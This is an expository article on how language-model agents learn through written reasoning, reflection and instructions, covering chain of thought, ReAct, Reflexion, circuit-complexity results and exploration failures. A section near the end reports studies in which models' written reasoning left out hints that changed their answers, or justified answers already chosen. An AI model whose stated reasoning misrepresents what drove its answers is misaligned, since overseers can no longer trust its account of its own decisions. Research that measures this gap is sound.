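# Language-model agents that reason and learn in text, and the limits of policies written in words

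## Policies, values and the places where an agent can store what it learns

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions to reach a goal, such as running a command, opening a web page or playing a move in a game. Developers can improve such an agent by training the network further, which changes the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights alone and change the text that the network works from. The model can reason in writing before it acts, write down why an earlier attempt failed, keep notes from one task to the next, or follow instructions that a person or another model has revised based on results. These methods are inexpensive, and anyone can read what the agent has learned. It is less clear how much an agent can learn this way. A few lines of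 instruction are enough to play some games perfectly, but a strong chess player's judgement of a position may not fit into any text short enough to use.

### Agents, rewards and values

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In the standard account, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) applies to games, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. In a board game, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is normally zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome, and producing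 one is called a rollout.

A policy is a rule, in any form, that determines what the agent does in each situation. It may name a single action or give every action a probability. A value function gives each state *s* a number *V(s)*, the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Similarly, *Q(s, a)* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. Many problems also use a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less, but in board games it is usually 1. An action that earns no reward can still lead to a state of high value, as a rook sacrifice may in chess.

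An agent with good value estimates can act well simply by taking the available action with the highest estimate. But even an excellent policy may contain no value estimates, and most written instructions are policies of this kind.

A language model reads text and produces the next token, a word or part of a word, over and over. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. In each round, the program describes the situation in text, extracts the action from the model's reply, carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example for tic-tac-toe. The prompt explains the rules, shows the board with a number in each empty square, and asks for a "thought", in which the model plans its move, and a "best_move", the number of a square. The thought is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that precedes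 the action. The model's context is all the text it has available when it produces the next token, including its own earlier output. In such a loop the policy depends on the context as much as on the network, so Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe the policy as a memory paired with a model.

### How training changes the weights

Reinforcement learning can adjust a network's policy directly, using policy-gradient methods. The agent makes several attempts, a scoring program assigns each one a reward, and training changes the weights to make actions from high-scoring attempts more probable and actions from low-scoring attempts less probable. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises expected reward fastest.

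They struggle with credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions caused the final success or failure. Plaat explains that the more steps there are between an action and the reward, the less reliable the reward is as a measure of that action. One remedy is to train a value function, called the critic, alongside the policy and to judge each action by whether the outcome was better than the critic had estimated.

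Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task, with rewards *r₁* to *r_G*, and each attempt receives a score relative to the group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the policy. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group has no effect. The basic method also gives every token in an attempt the same score,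 so a mistake in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the good steps.

### Weights, text and code

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while the agent learns. An agent that uses a frozen model must store what it learns outside the weights, and the two main options are text that enters the model's context and program code that the agent can run.

The places where an agent can store what it learns differ in how long a lesson lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent repairing a reported fault. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. This feedback acts through the context and affects only that episode, unless some memory carries it into the next. If developers later train the model on the collected successes and failures, the same experience changes the weights,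 which affect every future task. The survey gives Voyager, an agent for the video game *Minecraft* that builds up a library of executable skills, as an example of storage as code.

An interpreter executes a stored program exactly as written, whereas a lesson stored as text has an effect only if the model uses it. The model may misread, misapply or overlook the lesson.

### Tic-tac-toe as numbers and as rules

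Plaat distinguishes three ways to implement a policy or value function: a formula in code, a lookup table, and a network whose weights approximate the function. Instructions to a language model are a fourth. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to compare such instructions with a complete lookup table.

Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold an X or an O, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which cannot arise in play. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, used a computer to enumerate those that can and found 5,478, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as one. Cox, in *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*, counted positions by the number of marks on the board. His counts, which include 1 for the empty board, 204 after six plays and 15 for full boards, also total 765.

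One fills in a value table by working backwards from the finished games, which are worth +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. A position with X to move takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and a position with O to move takes the lowest. The empty board has a value of 0 because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A player who has the table can choose a move by looking up the positions that each legal move would produce, without understanding the game.

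The same quality of play fits into eight rules, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in a tic-tac-toe program of 1972. The player goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits:

1. Complete a row of three if possible.
2. Block a row that the opponent could complete next turn.
3. Make a fork, a move that creates two threats at once.
4. Prevent the opponent's fork, by occupying the square concerned. If there are several such squares, make two in a row instead, so that the opponent has to block, but not where the block would itself produce a fork.
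5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side square.

Suppose X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move. The table gives O a value of 0 for each of the four side squares and a loss for each of the two remaining corners. The rules also lead O to a side square. X could create a fork by taking either free corner, so rule 4 applies and O has to make two in a row. If O does this by taking a corner, X must block in the last corner, which creates a fork. If O takes a side square, X's block does not create one.

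If O takes the corner anyway, X forks, O blocks one of the two threats, and X completes the other row. The defeat comes three plays after the mistake, and O's last move was not an error. A learner who knows only that the game was lost might still blame that final block, which is a small example of the credit assignment problem. The error is visible in the value table, because the value falls from a draw to a loss at the corner move and nowhere else. A written lesson could record the same discovery in one sentence, saying that O should play a side square when X holds opposite corners.

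A table can leave out most positions. Lomont proved that a player who opens in the centre needs stored moves for only 22 positions, and found that another 74 entries are enough for playing second. The resulting table of 96 entries never loses. Over 100,000 games as second player against random moves, it won 85.1%, while a player that chose among the best moves in the full tree won 77.6%, and neither lost a game. The values behind both assume a perfect opponent, so they rate all drawn positions alike and don't show in which of them a weak opponent is more likely to make a mistake. An agent that learned its values from games against one particular opponent would have different values.

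Small omissions in a text can cause serious errors. *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy* (Rapaport, 2002) reproduces a shorter list of six rules from an encyclopedia, written for player X, who conventionally moves first. The list has no rule about the centre, so a second player who followed it would answer a corner opening by taking another corner, which lets X force a win.

The length of a policy also depends on the language it is written in. *Automated Inference of Graph Transformation Rules* (2024) expressed non-losing play as formal rules for rewriting a graph of the board. The rule sets were smaller than a full list of the moves but still large, and individual rules had to specify much of the board. Eight lines of English are enough because the reader can already recognise a row, a threat or a fork in any orientation, so the text does not have to explain how.

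### What it means for a policy to fit in text

Whether a policy fits in text therefore depends on who reads the text. Take a frozen model *M* and a length limit *L*. With a text *c* in its context, *M* acts in some definite way and earns an average reward *J(M, c)*. A policy π with average reward *J(π)* is text-expressible for *M* if some text *c* no longer than *L* gives

*J(M, c)* ≥ *J(π)* − ε,

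where ε is a small loss that one is prepared to accept. The model need not make the same moves as π, so long as it does nearly as well.

Without the limit on length, the definition would exclude very little, since one could write out the whole policy as a table and ask the model to look up its move. This is practical for tic-tac-toe, where the table's 5,478 short lines fit into the context of many current models, but impossible for chess, where Plaat puts the size of the tree at 10⁴⁷. The definition also depends on the model. If *M* has already learned to play well in training, "play to win" may be an adequate text, but the skill is then in the weights. Finding out what a text contributes therefore requires comparing *M* with the text against *M* with only the rules of the game.

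Arguments about the limits of text often conflate three questions: whether a text exists that a careful reader could follow to good results, whether the given model can carry it out, and whether an agent can find it from its own experience. A policy is text-expressible for a model only if the answers to the first two are yes, but it can be text-expressible even if no agent would ever find the text.

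Written instructions adequate for playing tic-tac-toe have existed for decades, so bad play must have another cause. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes games in which Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked an immediate winning move and GPT-4o failed to deal with an opponent's threats. Those models are long out of date and their blunders don't show what current models can do, but a missing written rule about completing a row is not a plausible explanation for them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the gap between working out an action and taking it, using a task in which the model chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model had to score each option by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus for having seldom been tried, and then choose the option with the highest score. Its written working identified the right option 89% of the time, yet it often chose another. *The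 belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a small grid world and found that a model could contain information relevant to the task and still behave poorly, and that the gap narrowed after the model had reasoned in writing.

Finding the text is a separate difficulty. *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) reports that children's strategies for the game consist of rules and that children add new ones one at a time. An agent that writes its own instructions faces a similar task using only its trajectories and rewards, and if its opponents never set up a fork, it has no chance to discover rule 4. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no adequate text exists, whereas finding one text that works shows both that such a text exists and that the model can carry it out.

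## Reasoning step by step in text

Whether a language model can carry out an instruction depends partly on how much it may write before it has to act. "Apply these hundred swaps in order" is a short, clear rule that a person with a pencil could easily follow. A model that must give the final arrangement at once has nowhere to keep the intermediate arrangements, but a model that can reason in writing can keep them in its text.

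### Chain-of-thought prompting

People used to show a frozen model a new task by putting a few questions with their answers into its context, followed by a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working between each question and its answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

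Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse with this method because the working they wrote was fluent but illogical. The method also helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one step.

Wei and colleagues also tested which feature of the working mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, it did about as well as with no working, so the extra tokens alone were not enough. The same happened when it wrote the working after the answer, which suggests that the benefit does not come merely from recalling relevant knowledge. To benefit, the model had to write the intermediate results, in words or figures, before it answered.

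### ReAct: thoughts between actions

A model that only reasons has to rely on the facts in its weights and its context, and one invented fact can make the rest of its reasoning wrong. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had the model alternate between reasoning and acting so that it could look things up along the way. A ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *L* is the set of all possible texts. A choice from *L*, called a thought, does not affect the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context the model uses to choose its next action.

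The trace below condenses an example that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand for the model to imitate. The question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, and the agent can search Wikipedia.

| Round | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out when each magazine started. | Search for *Arthur's Magazine* | A literary periodical from Philadelphia, 1844–1846 |
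| 2 | The first one dates from 1844. Now the other. | Search for *First for Women* | A women's magazine, started in 1989 |
| 3 | 1844 is earlier than 1989. | Finish with *Arthur's Magazine* | |

The researchers tried the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as cleaning a lettuce and putting it on the table. With the best of six prompts, PaLM 540B completed 71% of the games. When the researchers deleted the thoughts from the same examples, the model's best result was 45%, and it often failed to break the job into parts or lost track of what it had already done. In a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

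The gain was smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for chain of thought without searching. When Yao and colleagues read samples of the trajectories, they found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action. Combining the two methods, so that the model fell back on its own knowledge when searching didn't produce an answer, raised accuracy to 35.1%.

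*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thought and action explains the results on tasks like ALFWorld. It attributes them to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and reports that even using synonyms affected performance. Resemblance cannot fully explain the gap between 45% and 71%, because the prompts for both figures used the same example tasks. It may still explain why the thoughts were good, since a model can imitate the pattern of a thought as easily as that of an action.

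### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning has since made hand-written examples much less important. The model writes reasoning of any length and then an answer, a program checks the answer, and a method such as GRPO updates the weights. Nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this procedure raised its R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that the model's reasoning grew longer during training.

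Written reasoning, or "thinking", is now a standard feature, and some developers let users turn it on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off, using the same weights. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to think with ordinary instruction-following models and found the thinking models ahead on four of six benchmarks. The thinking models made fewer logical errors to begin with on two tests with images, while on visual puzzles they did better mainly because they recovered from their errors two to three times as often.

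The habit of checking a result and starting again is now largely in the weights, so instructions no longer have to supply it.

### Why writing helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 stages to produce its next token, however many steps the question requires. But each token the model writes joins the input and goes through the whole stack, so the first layer can then use a result from the top layer.

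Suppose a model has to work out the order of five cups after a long list of instructions, each of which is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the five places. If the cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, then moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD, and then swapping the second and fifth gives EDACB. A model that writes down the order after each instruction only has to do one easy step at a time, while a model that answers at once has to work through the whole list within its layers.

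Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem about circuits. A circuit consists of gates that compute AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length and a gate may have any number of inputs. The theorem has two parts:

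- A transformer with a fixed number of layers, which stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits and writes nothing before its answer, can solve only problems in AC⁰.
- For any problem that circuits of size *T* can solve, where *T* is polynomial in the input length *n*, some transformer of this kind can solve it with about *T* written steps, provided the list of numbers that represents each token grows in proportion to log *n*.

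To prove the second part, Li and colleagues number the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on. The transformer then writes one gate's output per token. The encoding of each position in the text specifies the type of the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, fetches the two input values, and the rest of the layer computes the gate. Each step computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is. A row of dots would store none of these values, which Li and colleagues say is why the dots in Wei's experiment did not help.

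They also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five elements. Without written steps, accuracy stayed at around 20%, the rate of random guessing among five options, for most of the list lengths and network depths they tried. With the running result written out, the networks learned the task. A control network received the same intermediate results as extra training targets but could not write them down and read them back. It did worse than the network that wrote them, especially with few layers.

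Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much text a transformer needs to write. They let the precision of its numbers grow with log *n*, which makes it somewhat more powerful, and found that its limits depend on how much it writes. The first row of the table restates earlier work.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
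|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with added gates that take a majority vote |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in L, those solvable with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | At least every regular language, meaning anything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide in one reading |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

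A logarithmic number of steps adds little because so few texts of that length exist that a circuit could try them all in parallel, as Li and colleagues explain for their own version of the result. With a step for every item of input, the model can keep a running record, which lets it compose any number of permutations.

Some of these separations are proven, and others depend on a conjecture. No AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a string contains an even number of ones, or compose long lists of five-element permutations, so transformers with fixed precision provably need to write out intermediate steps for these tasks. With logarithmic precision, the limit without writing is TC⁰, and the permutation task lies outside it only if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two differ, but *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain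 of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) still had to assume it. If the classes are equal, the permutation example fails for logarithmic precision, but the results for fixed precision stand. So does the equivalence with P, which depends on assumptions about the details of an idealised transformer and not on a conjecture.

Extra layers can sometimes replace written intermediate steps. Yehudai and colleagues studied questions that break down into a tree of smaller ones, as (6 + 2) × (4 − 5) breaks down into an addition, a subtraction and a product. A transformer with nearly as many layers as the tree has levels can answer without writing intermediate steps, because it handles all the questions on one level at the same time. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer can handle trees of any size if it writes roughly one token per node, but it must produce those tokens one after another.

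All of these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without limit. They do not show that training finds such weights, or at what length a particular model will fail. But they do imply that the definition of a text-expressible policy must fix how much the model may write before answering, along with the model and the length of the instructions. The instruction "Apply the permutations in order" is adequate for a model that may write out intermediate steps, but for long enough lists it is useless to the same model if it must answer at once.

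### Where written reasoning gives little or does harm

If the benefit comes from storing intermediate results, it should be largest on tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in 110 research papers containing 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain of thought, which used more computation.

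Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, questions with an equals sign in the question or the response accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. To separate planning from execution, the researchers had models first write a solution as a program or a set of logical formulas. Models usually did better when they worked through this plan in writing than when they stated its result at once, and better still when a program interpreter or logic solver executed it. Written reasoning is thus a general but unreliable way to execute a procedure, and an agent that can write the procedure as code and run it has a better way.

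On some tasks, models answer less accurately when they reason first. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words. The clearest case used artificial grammars, which are hidden rules that generate strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to judge whether a new string came from the same grammar. Half of the new strings did, so guessing would give 50%, and the other half differed from a valid string by one letter. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

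The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing o1-preview, whose reasoning they could not switch off, with GPT-4o answering directly. Part of the drop may come from other differences between the two models.

Reasoning consistently hurt performance on two more tasks. All six image-reading models did worse at recognising a face among similar ones after reasoning about it in words. Models learning labels that followed a simple rule with exceptions needed up to 331% more rounds of practice when they reasoned, perhaps because reasoning drew them towards the rule. Results on the remaining three tasks were mixed. Reasoning generally helped models spot logical contradictions, where they can draw on formal logic that most human participants never learned.

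GPT-4o's direct answers show that it could pick up much of the grammar from 15 examples in a single pass through the network. When the model reasoned first, it relied on whatever regularities it could put into words, which were a less reliable guide to the grammar. Suggesting more suitable ways to reason helped, but accuracy remained far below that of the direct answers.

The models in these experiments are old. Tests of newer models used different tasks, so they do not settle whether the grammar result still holds, but they do show that reasoning can still do harm. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate on simple operations on the letters of a string when the prompt contained one example, mainly because of errors in recognising palindromes. It made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what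 a speaker means, but led models away from a correct first answer on some trick questions and questions of everyday physics. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed up the grammar result by testing whether reasoning also weakens the associations that a model has absorbed from statistics, which tests of implicit bias may measure. In some settings, reasoning cut the measured bias by up to 91%. The study also found limits to this explanation, but the effect suggests that relying less on absorbed patterns is not always harmful.

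The benefit of reasoning in text depends on its length as well as the type of task. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. One explanation, described in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), is that errors build up from step to step. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being correct, a hundred steps would all be correct only 37% of the time. A model that notices and repairs its errors can reason correctly for more steps, which is presumably why this ability matters so much in trained reasoners. The same paper proposes limits on attention as another explanation for the fall in accuracy.

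Too much reasoning can keep an agent from acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to do a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which it used correctly when thinking was switched off. In another case, the agent reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

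### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's answer may depend on things that its written chain of thought never mentions, even though the text looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, specious figures in a source swayed all four models about as much as a plausible account of the source's methods did, whether thinking was on or off. The influence was there before the reasoning began, and the reasoning did not correct it, so one cause of the answer lay outside the chain of thought. We cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the models mentioned the figures.

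A model can also start from an answer and then reason to justify it, even when the text presents the reasoning first. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that models often started from the options and looked for a justification. Making them reach a conclusion before matching it to an option reduced the problem.

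In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested directly whether models' written reasoning omits things that influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Miles Turpin and colleagues had found similar omissions in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length. Turpin's team arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, but hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

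The written reasoning can still affect what the model does. When Yao and colleagues edited two thoughts in a failing ALFWorld game, deleting an invented statement from one and adding hints to the other, the agent changed course and completed the task. In Wei's experiment, reasoning written after the answer did not help, so reasoning written before it must have contributed something. How much the answer depends on the text probably varies with the task. On a long list of permutations, a model with too few layers to find the answer in one pass has to get its intermediate results from what it has written. It does not need them for a multiple-choice question that it could answer at once, so the reasons it writes there can be incomplete or invented without affecting the answer.

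An agent's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to its policy because it may omit cues that the agent used. Suppose someone condensed the reasoning from a thousand successful attempts into instructions for another model. The instructions would include what the first model wrote down, but not any cue it used without mentioning. The second model would then do as well only if it happened to respond to the same cue.

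## Learning from failure by written reflection

An agent that retries a failed task with an empty context has lost everything it saw and wrote the first time. Copying the failed trajectory into the new context would preserve it, but a long list of actions does not show which one was the mistake. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), a model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time. The agent then tries again with this reflection in its context.

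### The Reflexion loop

A Reflexion agent has three components. The actor attempts the task, using ReAct or plain chain of thought. The evaluator scores the attempt, and may be a language model, a hand-written rule, a set of program tests or a comparison with the correct answer. The self-reflection model writes the reflection. A memory holds the most recent reflections, at most one to three of them, because the models of the time could take in only short contexts. The loop runs as follows:

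1. Start with an empty memory.
2. Let the actor attempt the task with the memory in its context, and record the trajectory.
3. Let the evaluator score the trajectory, and stop if it counts as a success.
4. Give the trajectory, the score and the memory to the self-reflection model, which writes a reflection.
5. Add the reflection to the memory, and delete the oldest one if the memory is over its limit.
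6. Reset the task and return to step 2, unless the attempts have run out.

Shinn and colleagues compare the reflection to a gradient because it gives the agent a direction for change. A reward of 0 shows only that the attempt failed, but in a reflection the model can name the action to replace, so behaviour can change after a single failure. However, the reflection is only the model's guess about the cause of that failure, whereas a policy-gradient method estimates its direction from the rewards of many attempts. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that improvement is not guaranteed.

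### The mug and the desk lamp

One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, which means holding the mug and switching on the lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug, but then planned to look for a lamp and went on to desk 2, which had none. There it wrote that it had found a lamp and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

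In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that next time it would go to desk 1 first because the lamp was there. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

The diagnosis was probably wrong. The order made no difference, since the agent took the mug first in the successful attempt too. Its real mistakes were overlooking a lamp in plain view and then inventing one, neither of which is in the reflection. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location. A reflection can lead to success even if its explanation of the failure is false, so success on the next attempt does not confirm the explanation.

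### Results from 2023

The ALFWorld experiment used 134 games and a simple evaluator that flagged an attempt if the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the games over 12 trials. A ReAct agent that restarted flagged attempts without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result. Many of the ReAct agent's remaining failures began with a false belief, such as that it was holding an object it had never picked up.

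On 100 HotPotQA questions, reflection raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when it had to search Wikipedia, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant passages. A program compared each answer with the correct one and reported only whether it was right. When the agent retried without reflection, it solved none of the questions it had failed at first. Shinn and colleagues also found that showing the agent a reflection along with its previous trajectory raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing it the trajectory alone.

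On programming tasks, the agent had no access to the official tests, so it wrote up to six of its own. It ran its program against them, reflected on any failures and revised the program. Only the final program was scored, which makes the scores comparable with those for a single attempt.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
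| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems, in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems, in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Faulty tests caused the drop on MBPP in Python. Of the programs that passed all the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the agent stops revising and submits it. A test that rejects a correct program does less harm, because the model may identify the test as faulty and keep the program.

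Shinn and colleagues used the 50 Rust problems to separate the effect of the tests from that of the reflections. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not determine when a program was already correct and went on to make harmful changes. With tests but no written reflections, it again solved 60%, because the revisions did not fix the errors that the tests and compiler caught. With both, it solved 68%. This pattern is plausible, but the gain over GPT-4 alone is only four problems, so chance could account for much of it.

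Reflexion did not improve the HumanEval score of a weaker model, StarChat-beta, which averaged 26% over eight runs with and without it. The model may have written poor tests, diagnosed its failures poorly, or been unable to act on its diagnoses, and the score does not show which.

### Another attempt is not another task

ALFWorld puts the lamp back on desk 1 when it resets a game, so the note about the lamp's location is what the agent needs in that room but is useless or misleading in any other. The score of 130 out of 134 counts games the agent completed after repeated attempts in the same room. It does not measure how well the agent would do on its first attempt in a new one.

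A lesson that transfers to other tasks would be more general, such as "Before searching for an object, check whether you have already seen it." The model could have written this after the failure with the mug, but the agent tests a reflection only by attempting the same task again, so the general rule has no advantage over the note about desk 1. To select for general rules, an agent has to test them on tasks other than the ones that produced them.

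The distinction matters for the definition of a text-expressible policy because the average reward *J(M, c)* depends on which tasks are averaged. A sentence about a lamp is nearly a complete policy if the only task is set in one room, but it adds almost nothing to the average if the tasks are household jobs in general.

Solving a single task through repeated attempts can still be enough for a user, such as when a coding agent fixes a bug on its fifth try. This only works if the agent can safely repeat the task, which it can when running a program but not when sending an email or making a purchase.

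### The failure on WebShop

Reflexion made no progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because they saw no sign of improvement. The model's written reflections on its failures were not helpful.

Their explanation is that the task requires more varied behaviour than the agent produced. An ALFWorld game lists the places in the room, so an agent that has searched the drawers can go on to the shelves. In WebShop, the agent has to think of a search query, and shop search engines often handle ambiguous wording badly. Wikipedia is easier to search because it covers more subjects and needs less precise queries.

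If all the queries an agent tries return the same unsuitable products, its trajectories contain little evidence about which query would have worked. A reflection can draw on those trajectories and on what the model learned in training, but it cannot include the result of a search that no one has run. The agent needs to explore, which means taking actions for the information they yield, even if they look worse than the best action it knows.

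### Do language models explore?

Researchers often study exploration with bandit problems, which are repeated choices with unknown payoffs, as in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) used one with five buttons. The best button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

An agent that presses each button once and then always chooses the highest average so far can easily abandon the best button. If the best button pays nothing on its first press and any other button pays, the best button's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the agent never presses the best button again. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%. A bonus for seldom-tried options, as in the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, prevents this by leading the agent to try the best button again.

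With a basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the agent without a bonus. In more than 60% of the 500-round runs, it chose the best button only a few times and then abandoned it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many combinations of prompt and model, and only one explored well: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, chain of thought, and a program-calculated summary of how often it had pressed each button and with what average payoff. GPT-4 failed when the same prompt gave it the raw history instead of the summary.

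Later models still tended to settle too early. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had models search a tree with hidden rewards, where some branches give high rewards at first and then stop improving, while others start low and end high. With 60 queries, GPT-5 found a reward equal to 77% of the maximum. A search program a few lines long, which chose at random but favoured branches that had given high rewards, reached 97%. Reasoning before each query did not solve the problem. With 36 queries, GPT-5 mini did worse with reasoning than without it on this task and two others.

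Withholding some of the history from the model did help. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. This improved the language models' performance, even though the researchers had proved that an ideal searcher could gain nothing from it on their tasks. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found a likely reason. They asked five frontier models to choose experiments in tasks such as designing proteins and catalysts. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces but proposed experiments close to those already in the context. When they reasoned without a statistical tool, a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel choices. Removing the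 history from the context restored exploration.

Reflexion puts material from past failures into the context, which could make the next attempt similar to the previous ones. Adding "try something different" to a reflection may not help, because the models in Akke's tests already intended to do so but could not do it reliably, even though such an instruction is easy to write and understand.

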